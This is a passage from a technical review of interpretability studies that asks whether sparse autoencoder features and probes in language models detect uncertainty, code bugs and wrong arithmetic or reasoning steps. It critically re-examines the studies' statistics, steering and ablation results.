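Entropy is more relevant to facts when researchers measure it on answers to factual questions. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Harshavardhan, 2026) does this by sampling 20 answers from Gemma 2 2B to each of 400 questions. The paper proposes that features compete when the model is unsure, so that one tends to be weak when another is strong. These negative correlations were stronger for high-entropy questions in 2 of the 13 layers tested. A related score for individual questions predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.689, but the probability of the model's top token was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.808.

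The strongest difference was in layer 0, which Harshavardhan interprets as uncertainty in the word embeddings before any attention. This can't be right as stated, because the measurements come from the last token, whose embedding contains nothing about the rest of the question. Steering along the difference between two competing features changed 20% of answers, compared with 14% for a random direction. This shows that the steering had a modest effect on the output, but not that it specifically affected the model's uncertainty.

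Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate doubt from error. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B about 7,000 multiple-choice exam questions and measured entropy over the four answer letters. The quarter with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then looked for features that were stronger than on confident, correct answers:

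| Stronger on | Name in the study | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain correct answers only | Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 |
| Confident wrong answers only | Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both | Confounded | 102 | 934 |

Removing one uncertainty feature from Llama cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, and Patel and colleagues call this group of features functionally essential. However, the removed feature is in the last layer, where it might help to produce the answer letter, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the feature represents uncertainty.

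Removing the incorrectness features had almost no effect, lowering Llama's accuracy by an average of 0.03 points. The features also predicted errors barely better than chance. Some may be false positives, since the study tested thousands of features at the 5% level without correcting for multiple tests. At that level, 10,000 unrelated features would produce at least 250 false positives in the expected direction. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features were still classified that way, and most of the others were reclassified as confounded.

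Removing 55 confounded features from Llama had a clearer effect on 7,000 new questions, raising accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cutting average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Removing random features changed neither figure much. Patel and colleagues present this as an improvement. However, the edited model was far more confident overall and still got 37% of the questions wrong, so anyone using its entropy to spot wrong answers might be worse off.

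A classifier using three confounded features from layer 18 predicted whether Llama's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. Accuracy rose to 81% when the model answered only the 53% of questions on which the classifier was most confident. When the model could instead choose "I don't know" as a fifth option, it did so on only 9% of questions and got 64% of the rest right. When the classifier skipped 10% of questions, accuracy was 66%, so much of its apparent advantage comes from skipping more questions. Output entropy alone had a slightly better AUROC of 0.805, but it is available only after the model has run through all its layers.

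## Which features respond to bugs in code?

Code is convenient for finding features that track errors, because running a program usually shows whether it works. Researchers have looked for two signals. One responds to a bug in code the model is reading, much as a feature for false claims would respond to a false sentence. The other predicts that the model's own solution will fail before the model starts writing it. This second signal is closer to uncertainty about a fact.

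### The code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In the smallest of their three dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on many kinds of coding error. In a Python function that adds two numbers, `left` and `right`, the feature fired where the return line misspelled `right` as `rihgt`. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in a user's walking directions in English, so it is not a general typo detector. Other errors that activated it included `1 / 0` and a function call with −1 as the number of times to print a message.

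The feature activates on ordinary text in which code writes to a null pointer, adds a string to an integer, overflows an array, asserts that 1 equals 2, or exits with an error code. Most of these make a program crash or report a failure. Some are deliberate, and a script can be right to exit with an error code. The strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues published include a function named `thisFunctionCrashes` and a loop that repeats until 0 equals 1. The feature may therefore represent code that is about to fail visibly more than code that contains a programmer's mistake. The call with −1 is an exception, since Python would print nothing. The published examples do not show whether the feature responds to a function that runs without errors but returns the wrong number.

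Changing the feature altered Claude's predictions of what the code would do. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on a correct version of the function, Claude wrote an error message saying that Python cannot add two integers. When they clamped it to −5 times its maximum on the misspelled version, Claude gave the answer the correct function would have returned. With an extra input prompt at the end of the session, the same clamping made Claude rewrite the function without the typo, though this result depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

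These demonstrations use single prompts, and they don't show how many bugs the feature misses. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent other kinds of error. They also found that a feature can respond both to code with a security vulnerability and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities, so the problem of distinguishing errors from discussion of errors arises in code too.

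### Predicting failure before the code exists

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025) adapts Ferrando and colleagues' method to the second kind of signal. Tahimic and Cheng tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B on exercises from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a benchmark of 1,000 short tasks. Each prompt contained a description, three tests and a comment to prompt a solution. A solution counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and 29.9% did.

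The researchers recorded *Gemma Scope* features at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. They split the problems in the same proportions as Ferrando and colleagues, using half to search for features. They used t-statistics to choose two features for prediction and separation scores to choose two for steering.

| Purpose | Layer | Selection score | Tokens it promotes or responds to |
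|---|---|---|---|
| Predict failure | 19 | t = 5.68 | "None" and similar words |
| Predict success | 16 | t = 5.09 | formatting |
| Steer towards correct code | 16 | s = 0.221 | spaces, tabs, comments |
| Steer towards incorrect code | 25 | s = 0.201 | "8" and "eight" |

The separation scores are low. About 150 of the 500 problems used in the search would have had correct solutions. With groups of that size, if 5,000 features each fired at random on half of the prompts, the best would score about 0.18. The search covered hundreds of thousands of features, although most would rarely be active at that token.

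Tahimic and Cheng recorded the failure and success features before the model had written a solution, so the features could only reflect the exercise and anything the model had already computed about its answer. This doesn't fit their interpretation of the failure feature as a detector of anomalies in code, or their suggestion that the success feature responds to neat formatting rather than correctness. A feature that responds to difficult exercises would also predict failure.

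### Is an F1 of 0.82 better than guessing?

The main positive result is that the failure feature predicts incorrect code with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985, which gives an F1 of 0.821. But 70.1% of the model's solutions were wrong. If a detector flags every solution, its recall is 1 and its precision equals the failure rate $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{2 \times 0.701}{1.701} = 0.824 .$$

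The feature does slightly worse than this. The table shows the same comparison for the success feature and for the chat version of the model, which got 38.4% of the problems right.

| Prediction | Model | Feature's F1 | F1 of always making that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | base | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Failure | chat | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Success | base | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The gap between 0.821 and 0.504 arises mainly because failures are more common than successes. Tahimic and Cheng conclude from this gap that models represent incorrect code but not correct code. However, only the success feature outperforms the trivial detector, which suggests otherwise.

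The failure feature's behavior at the chosen threshold can be estimated from its reported precision and recall. If the 70.1% failure rate holds for the test problems, then out of 1,000 solutions the feature flags about 690 of the 701 wrong ones and 292 of the 299 right ones. A developer who used it as an alarm would have to review 98% of the solutions.

For data with very uneven classes, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a study of security vulnerabilities, recommend measures such as balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares, which for the failure feature are the share of wrong solutions it flags and the share of right solutions it leaves alone:

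$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{690}{701} + \frac{7}{299}\right) \approx 0.50 .$$

Guessing also gives 0.50, while the success feature reaches about 0.60. Both features have an AUROC of about 0.6, so the failure feature contains a weak signal. Most of that signal is lost when the threshold flags nearly everything. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 would tend to do this, because flagging everything already gives a high F1.

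The failure feature's F1 rose to 0.986 when Tahimic and Cheng raised the temperature from 0 to 1.4, which makes the model choose less likely tokens more often. They take this as a sign that errors stay detectable under random sampling. However, by the formula above, a detector that flags everything would also score 0.986 if about 97% of solutions failed, and a small model could plausibly fail that often at such a high temperature. More failures are also the most likely cause of the rise, because temperature only affects how the model picks tokens once it starts writing. The feature is recorded before that, at the end of the prompt, so with a fixed threshold it would flag the same prompts at every temperature, and only the number of correct flags could change.

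A supervised probe can do much better at the same point. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, and the model failed 266 of them on the first attempt. A linear probe on the activations at the last prompt token predicted success with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from every coordinate of the activations.

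The models and tasks differ, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.6 doesn't measure what the dictionary loses. It does show that the activations before a model writes code can contain far more information about success than Tahimic and Cheng's single feature captured in Gemma. But the probe may be recognising hard tasks. The set mixes easy, medium and hard problems, and the model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so tasks that need long solutions would fail more often. A researcher could test whether the probe detects the model's own limits by checking whether it predicts that model's failures better than another model's on the same tasks.

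### Steering and removing the features

Tahimic and Cheng steered Gemma 2 2B with the feature they had chosen for correct code and fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions. In one case, a function meant to count characters had assigned zero to every character, and the steered version counted them properly. But the same steering broke 14.66% of the right solutions. Out of 1,000 solutions, it would fix about 28 and break about 44:

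$$0.0404 \times 701 - 0.1466 \times 299 \approx -15.5 .$$

The pass rate would therefore fall by about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers chose the steering strength that fixed the most wrong solutions, without subtracting the number of correct solutions it broke.

They propose steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. If a share $q$ of the steered solutions would otherwise be wrong, this helps only when

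$$0.0404\,q > 0.1466\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.784 .$$

Only 70.3% of the solutions that the failure feature flags are incorrect. At least 78.4% would have to be incorrect for steering every flagged solution not to do more harm than good, assuming that flagged solutions respond to steering like the rest. A stricter threshold or a better detector might reach that level.

Steering with the feature chosen for incorrect code was less informative. Tahimic and Cheng used a multiple of 287, about ten times as large as for the other feature, and the model began repeating the digit 8. A control feature from layer 1 that did not separate right from wrong solutions also ruined the output at that strength.

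Removing a direction from the model's weights had a larger effect. Orthogonalizing the weights against the feature for correct code broke 83.6% of the solutions that had been right, compared with 19.0% for the control feature. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. In their example, however, the edited model wrote comments or nothing where it had previously written a working function. The direction promotes tabs, spaces and comments, so it may be necessary for writing any code, correct or not. A control feature with a similar role in formatting would test this better than one from layer 1.

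The control results also make the steering result less impressive. Orthogonalizing against the control feature fixed 5.5% of wrong solutions, more than steering with the feature for correct code (4.04%) or orthogonalizing against the one for incorrect code (2.2%). It also broke 19.0% of correct solutions, so its ratio of breaks to fixes was about the same as steering's. Almost any disturbance to a model changes some of its programs, and a few of those will happen to pass.

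Tahimic and Cheng also measured attention from the last token of the prompt. Steering towards correct code increased the share of attention on the tests by 14.6 percentage points, while steering towards incorrect code reduced it by 12.7. Neither increased attention to the problem description. They recommend prompts that emphasise test cases over long descriptions. This may be good advice, but the attention results don't establish it. The results come from two different layers and very different steering strengths, and steering towards correct code lowered the overall pass rate.

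In the chat version of the model, steering with the same feature at the same strength fixed 2.93% of wrong solutions. Tahimic and Cheng see this as evidence that fine-tuning reuses mechanisms from the base model, as Ferrando and colleagues had argued for refusals. The evidence is weaker for code than for refusals, because the feature has only a small effect in the base model and the failure feature's F1 in the chat model is only 0.01 higher than the F1 from flagging every solution.

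### Telling buggy Java from its repaired version

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) returned to bugs in code that already exists. They used pairs of Java functions, one with a bug and one with the repair:

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the bugs | Best F1 with SAE features | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | Recent bugs from 55 projects | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
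| Defects4J | 488 | Bugs from 17 projects | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval-Java | 162 | Bugs inserted on purpose | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

Melo and colleagues ran each function through GPT-2 Small or Gemma 2B and ranked the SAE features in each layer by how much their activations differed between the two versions. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the top features. They used a randomly chosen 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing. For comparison, they fine-tuned three other language models (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) and trained simpler classifiers on word counts. The SAE features gave the highest F1 on each dataset.

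Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so labelling every function as buggy gives an F1 of 0.67. The best score on HumanEval-Java is no higher than this baseline. The best scores on Defects4J (0.76) and GitBug-Java (0.89) are higher, but the GitBug-Java test set, 20% of the dataset, has only 36 functions, so each mistake changes accuracy by nearly three percentage points. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer and several numbers of features, and picking the best combination on such a small test set would inflate the result.

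Their ranking formula does not require a feature to be stronger on buggy code:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,a_j(x_i^{\text{buggy}}) - a_j(x_i^{\text{patched}})\,\right| .$$

Because the formula takes an absolute value, a feature that rises in half of the pairs and falls in the other half can rank highest. The formula finds features that are sensitive to edits, and the classifier must separate out those that indicate bugs. Real repairs follow common patterns, such as adding a check for missing values, and a classifier could learn those patterns without detecting the bug itself. In one of the study's examples, a function adds a slash to a database address even when there is no database name, and the repair moves the slash inside a check. One feature was strongly active where the buggy version joined pieces of text, but a correct function also has to join them.

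Melo and colleagues acknowledge that useful features might reflect token statistics or other superficial patterns. They did not train a classifier on the raw activations, so we cannot tell from the study whether the dictionary helped. Outperforming fine-tuned models is also weak evidence that it did, because those models had so few examples to learn from.

Shan and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE is poorly suited to this task, because the signal for a security vulnerability is faint and rare, and dropping it barely affects the reconstruction. In the deeper layers of the models they tested, the average difference between vulnerable and safe code was less than 5% of the total activation size. They therefore trained the SAE and a classifier together, adding the classifier's error to the loss:

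$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} .$$

The method, SAGE, outperformed larger models on three vulnerability datasets and improved one standard measure by up to 319%. That means the score roughly quadrupled, which is easier when the starting score is close to zero. The result supports adding labels during training, but because SAGE uses labels, it provides no evidence that unsupervised dictionaries contain features for vulnerabilities.

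### Planted bugs and independent mistakes

A signal that separates a buggy program from its repaired version may not help to judge whether a new program is correct. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) report evidence for this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, using difference-of-means directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made small changes to correct Python solutions, such as replacing `==` with `!=` or deleting a statement, and kept the altered programs that failed the tests, so each pair of programs differed only in the bug.

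The table shows how well directions from these pairs worked on new pairs, and how often they picked out the one correct program from four candidates. Unlike the altered programs, the wrong candidates were independent attempts at the task. The last column gives the result for directions built from independent attempts.

| Benchmark | New pairs with a planted bug | Choosing among four programs | Choosing among four, direction from independent attempts |
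|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction that was best at spotting planted bugs was worse for choosing among four programs than random guessing, which scores 25%. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer using the benchmark's own candidates, the score rose to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Adding rewritten versions of the buggy programs, with changes such as new variable names, made almost no difference.

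A planted bug may stand out because it clashes with the rest of an otherwise correct program, as `rihgt` does in a function whose inputs are `left` and `right`. But a wrong solution written from scratch can be consistent throughout and still solve the wrong problem. The Claude feature and the Java classifiers were both tested on code in which a local fault could stand out, so their success doesn't imply that they could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions as a whole.

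Current coding agents are also better at dealing with a known bug than at foreseeing one. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 real software changes that introduced a defect, which developers typically repaired about three months later. They asked 11 models to make the original change without mentioning the defect. On average, the models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but they both completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8%. When told about the defect, they resolved 91.2% of cases. Human developers had missed all of these defects at first, so the low score does not show that the models are worse than people. Asking the models to look ahead helped some of them, including Claude Opus 5, whose score rose by 11.3 percentage points, but it often made them worse at the original task.

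The benchmark measures only behaviour, so it does not show whether the models represented the defects internally without acting on them. Templeton and colleagues' tests of the code-error feature do not show this either, because they used code that Claude was reading rather than writing. A more direct test would record the activity of such a feature at the faulty line while a model writes a program that later fails, and compare it with the activity when the model reads the same line in someone else's code.

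## Which features respond to wrong steps in arithmetic and reasoning?

Language models usually solve mathematics problems in written steps, called a chain of thought, and a short program can check whether a step such as "5 + 8 = 13" is right. Unlike a misspelled variable, a wrong number looks as ordinary as a right one, so odd spelling cannot explain why a feature responds to wrong sums.

### What a check would read at each token

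Suppose Jane has 127 stamps, buys 245 and then receives 116 more. A model writes "127 + 245 = 472. 472 + 116 = 588. Jane has 588 stamps." The first sum should be 372 and the final answer 488. The table shows where three ideal features would fire.

| Text | Wrong sum | Contradicts an earlier number | Wrong value for this problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 + 245 | no | no | no |
| = | possibly | no | no |
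| 472, from the "4" onward | yes | no | yes |
| 472, copied into the second sum | no | no | yes |
| + 116 = | no | no | no |
| 588 | no | no | yes |
| Jane has 588 stamps | no | no | yes |

The first equals sign is marked "possibly" because a model writing the solution may already have selected 472 there. The second sum correctly adds a wrong number, so a feature for wrong sums would be inactive by the time the model gives its answer. A feature for contradictions would never activate, since each number matches the one before it.

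### Judging a step from its attribution graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether they could tell if a step is right from its attribution graph. They trained a transcoder for every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and replaced the MLPs with the transcoders. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on a token.

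For each step, they built a graph at its last token and kept the parts responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. They then summarised each graph $G_i$ as a list of numbers $\phi(G_i)$ and trained a classifier $f$, made of many small decision trees, to predict whether the step was correct:

$$\hat{y}_i = f(\phi(G_i)).$$

Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) looks for patterns in measurements that include the number of active features, their average and maximum strength, their spread across layers, the density of the connections, and the probability and entropy of the next token. These measurements don't record which features were active, so CRV cannot by itself identify a feature for wrong steps.

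The tasks were logical expressions built from "True" and "False", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. For the expressions, Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps that a program and a larger Llama model labeled the same way. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's labels. They also discarded everything after the first wrong step, because it is unclear whether a step like Jane's second sum should count as right.

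The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong steps. The best baseline uses only the model's output scores, and the linear probe uses the average activation over the step.

| Task | Steps | Wrong | CRV | Best baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.759 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.925 | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.559 |

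CRV scores highest on every task, but wrong steps are so rare that even its best score means many false alarms. In arithmetic, a threshold that catches 95% of wrong steps also flags 37% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, 120 of them wrong, it would catch about 114 wrong steps and flag roughly 3,660 correct ones. On GSM8K, catching 95% of wrong steps would mean flagging 80% of correct ones. Building a graph for every step is also far too slow for routine use, so Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool.

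### Is the classifier detecting errors or hard steps?

Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with graphs from the last token of the previous step, before the model had started writing the step being classified. The AUROC was 0.687 for logic, 0.860 for arithmetic and 0.703 for GSM8K. On GSM8K this is no real change from the result with graphs from the end of the step, although they conclude that end-of-step graphs work better. For word problems, the classifier therefore probably predicts which steps will be hard and gains little from the finished calculation, whereas in arithmetic the finished step does improve the prediction.

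Simpler cues could also help a classifier on GSM8K. The larger model had instructions to mark introductory phrases such as "Let's solve this step by step" as correct, so a classifier would gain by distinguishing such phrases from calculations. The number of active features is among the properties that differ most clearly between right and wrong steps. But each transcoder limits the number of active features per token, so if a graph covers all the earlier text, as attribution graphs normally do, the total mostly reflects the length of the text. None of the baselines uses length or type of step. In arithmetic, CRV kept its lead when expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators were considered separately, so the size of the expression is unlikely to be the whole explanation there.

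The shape of the graph matters less than the strength and influence of the features. Removing measures of shape, such as density and path length, lowered the arithmetic score from 0.925 to 0.909, while removing measures of the features' strength and influence lowered it to 0.883.

The comparison with linear probes is weak evidence that graphs contain more than activations do. On logic and GSM8K, the best probe used layer 0, where each vector represents a token before the model has done any computation. Supervised probes can do much better. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma 2 2B at the equals sign, just before the model writes a result. They predicted whether the first digit would be right with over 90% accuracy on three-digit sums, and with 80% to 90% accuracy on addition-only GSM8K steps. The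 task was easier than Zhao and colleagues' because the test sets were balanced and the equations had a fixed format, but the gap suggests that averaging over a whole step loses much of the signal.

CRV also transfers poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
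| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Only the classifier trained on arithmetic and tested on logic beat the best baseline on its new task. Zhao and colleagues infer that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph, but the results would be similar if the classifier had learned which steps are hard in each task. By contrast, the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained on isolated sums reached about 85% accuracy on the GSM8K steps without further training, although both tasks involved addition.

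Later papers apply similar graph statistics to other tasks. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses them on lines of code. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) finds that when a model answers from retrieved documents, the graphs for correct answers are deeper and denser than those for wrong ones.

### Correcting an answer by changing one feature

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to choose which features to change. In one case, Llama had to evaluate $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$. It computed $5+9=14$ but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, which gave 105. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained an unusually strong last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 to get 21, multiplied, and gave the correct answer, 147.

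In the other case, the expression was $-(5+(4\times 9))$. The model reached 41 and then wrote $-1-41=-42$. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it write $-1\times 41=-41$ instead.

Both features represent multiplication, not mistakes. Multiplication features were too active in one expression and not active enough in the other, so their strength indicates an error only to someone who already knows which operation should come next. The last-layer feature also acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so removing it may have done little more than stop the step from starting with "Multiply". Forbidding that word instead would be a useful control. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and do not report how often such changes succeed or what happens when they change random features.

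A probe that detects errors well may not help correct them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that predicted whether a chain of thought was correct with an AUROC of 0.95, and 0.79 at the first reasoning step. The models' stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones. The researchers tried four ways of using the probe's signal to correct errors, including steering and activation patching, but none worked. Sun and colleagues had slightly more success by asking the model to redo the steps their probe flagged. The model corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 wrong steps and usually introduced no errors into the 22 correct steps that the probe had flagged by mistake.

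### Why a model can add correctly and still accept a wrong sum

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. The study traces circuits of attention heads and MLPs instead of using an SAE, so it identifies the parts of the model that do the checking but gives no dictionary features for errors.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a word problem with a single-digit addition, a worked solution and the beginning of a verdict, which the model completed with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In some prompts the wrong number appeared once, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and in others it appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." A model scored a point only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted a correct counterpart.

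| Model | Error only in the sum | Same error in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

When a prompt stopped at the equals sign, all the models completed the addition correctly every time. But the results suggest that they judged finished solutions mostly by checking whether two numbers matched.

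To find the circuit, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection in the model affected the choice between "valid" and "invalid". In every model, 100 to 900 connections, under 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce the preference. The circuits included attention heads in the lower and middle layers that the researchers call consistency heads. These heads attend strongly from the digits of the final answer to the digits of the sum when the two match. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from a prompt whose numbers disagreed. The model became much better at rejecting repeated errors, while changing six random heads produced no such improvement. However, the researchers multiplied the replacement patterns by 3.1, so this effect also depends on values outside the normal range.

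The models don't use their own addition because it happens too late in the network. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a linear probe could decode the correct sum only in the higher layers, well after the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13. An attention head in layer 12 can access only what earlier tokens contain at that depth, so it can't use a sum that first appears around layer 20. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by copying the activation from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

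Jane's stamps are a harder version of the same problem, because 472 and 588 each appear twice without contradiction. The study covers only small models and sums below 20, though, and newer reasoning models behave differently. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserts errors into GSM8K solutions. Versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer without correcting the wrong step in the text in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3 4B corrected it openly in 42.7% of cases and without comment in another 20.1%. Simple digit matching cannot explain how models like these recover from a wrong number.

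### Features that follow reasoning words

Researchers also look for features of reasoning, often by contrasting worked solutions with ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to words common in it, such as "wait" and "therefore". They used six open models and two collections of reasoning text. For each configuration, they chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text.

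Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Some versions placed three tokens among unrelated words, and others inserted short phrases or tokens with the words that usually precede them. Across 22 configurations, 45% to 90% of the features showed at least a small, statistically significant increase in activation. These figures are raised by counting only the version with the strongest effect on each feature. But even when the average increase had to be at least 0.8 standard deviations, the inserted tokens activated 23% to 66% of the features in the three main models.

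For features that did not respond to inserted tokens, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects and wrote counterexamples. It tried to activate the feature with text that contained no reasoning, and to suppress it by paraphrasing reasoning that had activated it. None of the 248 features passed this test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

A useful but imperfect feature could fail this test, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. The main experiments also lack a positive control, meaning a feature known to be genuine that passes. The results show that a large difference in activity is poor evidence for a reasoning feature, but the models may still have features involved in reasoning.

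Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect word features. In their simplified model, a reasoning activation combines one fixed cue with a part that varies across many directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $g$ is random, with unit average energy spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ reduces the size of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a=b=1$, $k-1=100$ and $\lambda=0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other coordinates have a typical size of only 0.1, so most become zero. By the theorem, they keep at most 5.4% of their energy on average. The penalty thus favours a repeated word over reasoning that takes a different form each time.

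### Does the same problem affect error features?

The mathematical argument applies to errors, which also take many forms. The experimental result applies less directly, because it depends on the choice of comparison text. Worked solutions and web pages differ in almost every word. Minimal pairs such as "127 + 245 = 472" and "127 + 245 = 372" would rule out cues like "wait", provided the wrong answers in some sums are the right answers in others.

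The risk of a confound is greater when researchers collect right and wrong solutions as models write them. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an SAE on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from the training of reasoning models. A selected set of features separated the two groups clearly, but 99% of the good solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. A classifier that used only the words reached an AUROC of 0.75 on new examples. Another used only length, whether there was a boxed answer and whether the reasoning had a proper ending. It averaged 0.70, though this varied widely between splits of the data. A public SAE trained on ordinary text had no individual features that separated the groups well.

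Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mainly track whether a solution is complete. They trained their SAE for only 500 short steps, so it may have missed better features. Their result also doesn't mean that all signals of correctness come from wording. In Yuan and colleagues' study, a classifier based on the text scored 0.59, while the supervised probe reached 0.79 at the first step. The probe's score does not show that an SAE has isolated the signal in a few features.

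A reasoning model may express doubt without having detected a mistake. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a graph of feature contributions to trace why a model wrote "Wait" after proposing 70 as an answer. The main contributors were features that promote words for backtracking. The number 70 made no meaningful contribution, and the graph contained no features for verification or uncertainty. However, this is a single graph, and its features cover only what changed when the model was trained to reason, so the model could have checked its answer in parts carried over from the base model.

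### Dictionaries for whole steps

An ordinary SAE describes one token at a time, but a step may be wrong only as a whole. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, therefore built a dictionary for complete steps. Its encoder takes the earlier text and the step and produces one sparse vector. A decoder must then rebuild the step from that vector and the earlier text, so the vector needs to hold only what the step adds.

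Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and trained a small neural network on the vectors to predict whether a step was correct. The table gives the network's accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder school problems.

| Input to the classifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None, always choosing the more common label | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary SAE, features combined over the step | 74.4% | 86.9% |
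| Step-level SAE, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Step-level SAE, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% |

The step-level features are better on GSM8K, but an ordinary SAE does slightly better on MATH-500, where another language model supplied the labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have some information about whether a step is correct before generating it, but this experiment can't show that because the encoder takes the finished step as input. The encoder is also a retrained copy of the language model, so its features may not match those the original model uses to generate steps.

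The classifier's predictions still improved accuracy when Yang and colleagues used them to weight a vote among 16 sampled solutions to each problem. On three sets of school problems, accuracy was 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote.

*SAEPO* (2026) instead uses ordinary SAE features during training. It compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same question and uses the differences to choose which tokens get more credit. This raised average accuracy on mathematics and code across three models. Comparing solutions to the same question controls for difficulty, which CRV's classifier does not do, but the features could still reflect a solution's length or completeness rather than its correctness.

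## Do features detect hallucinations better than linear probes?

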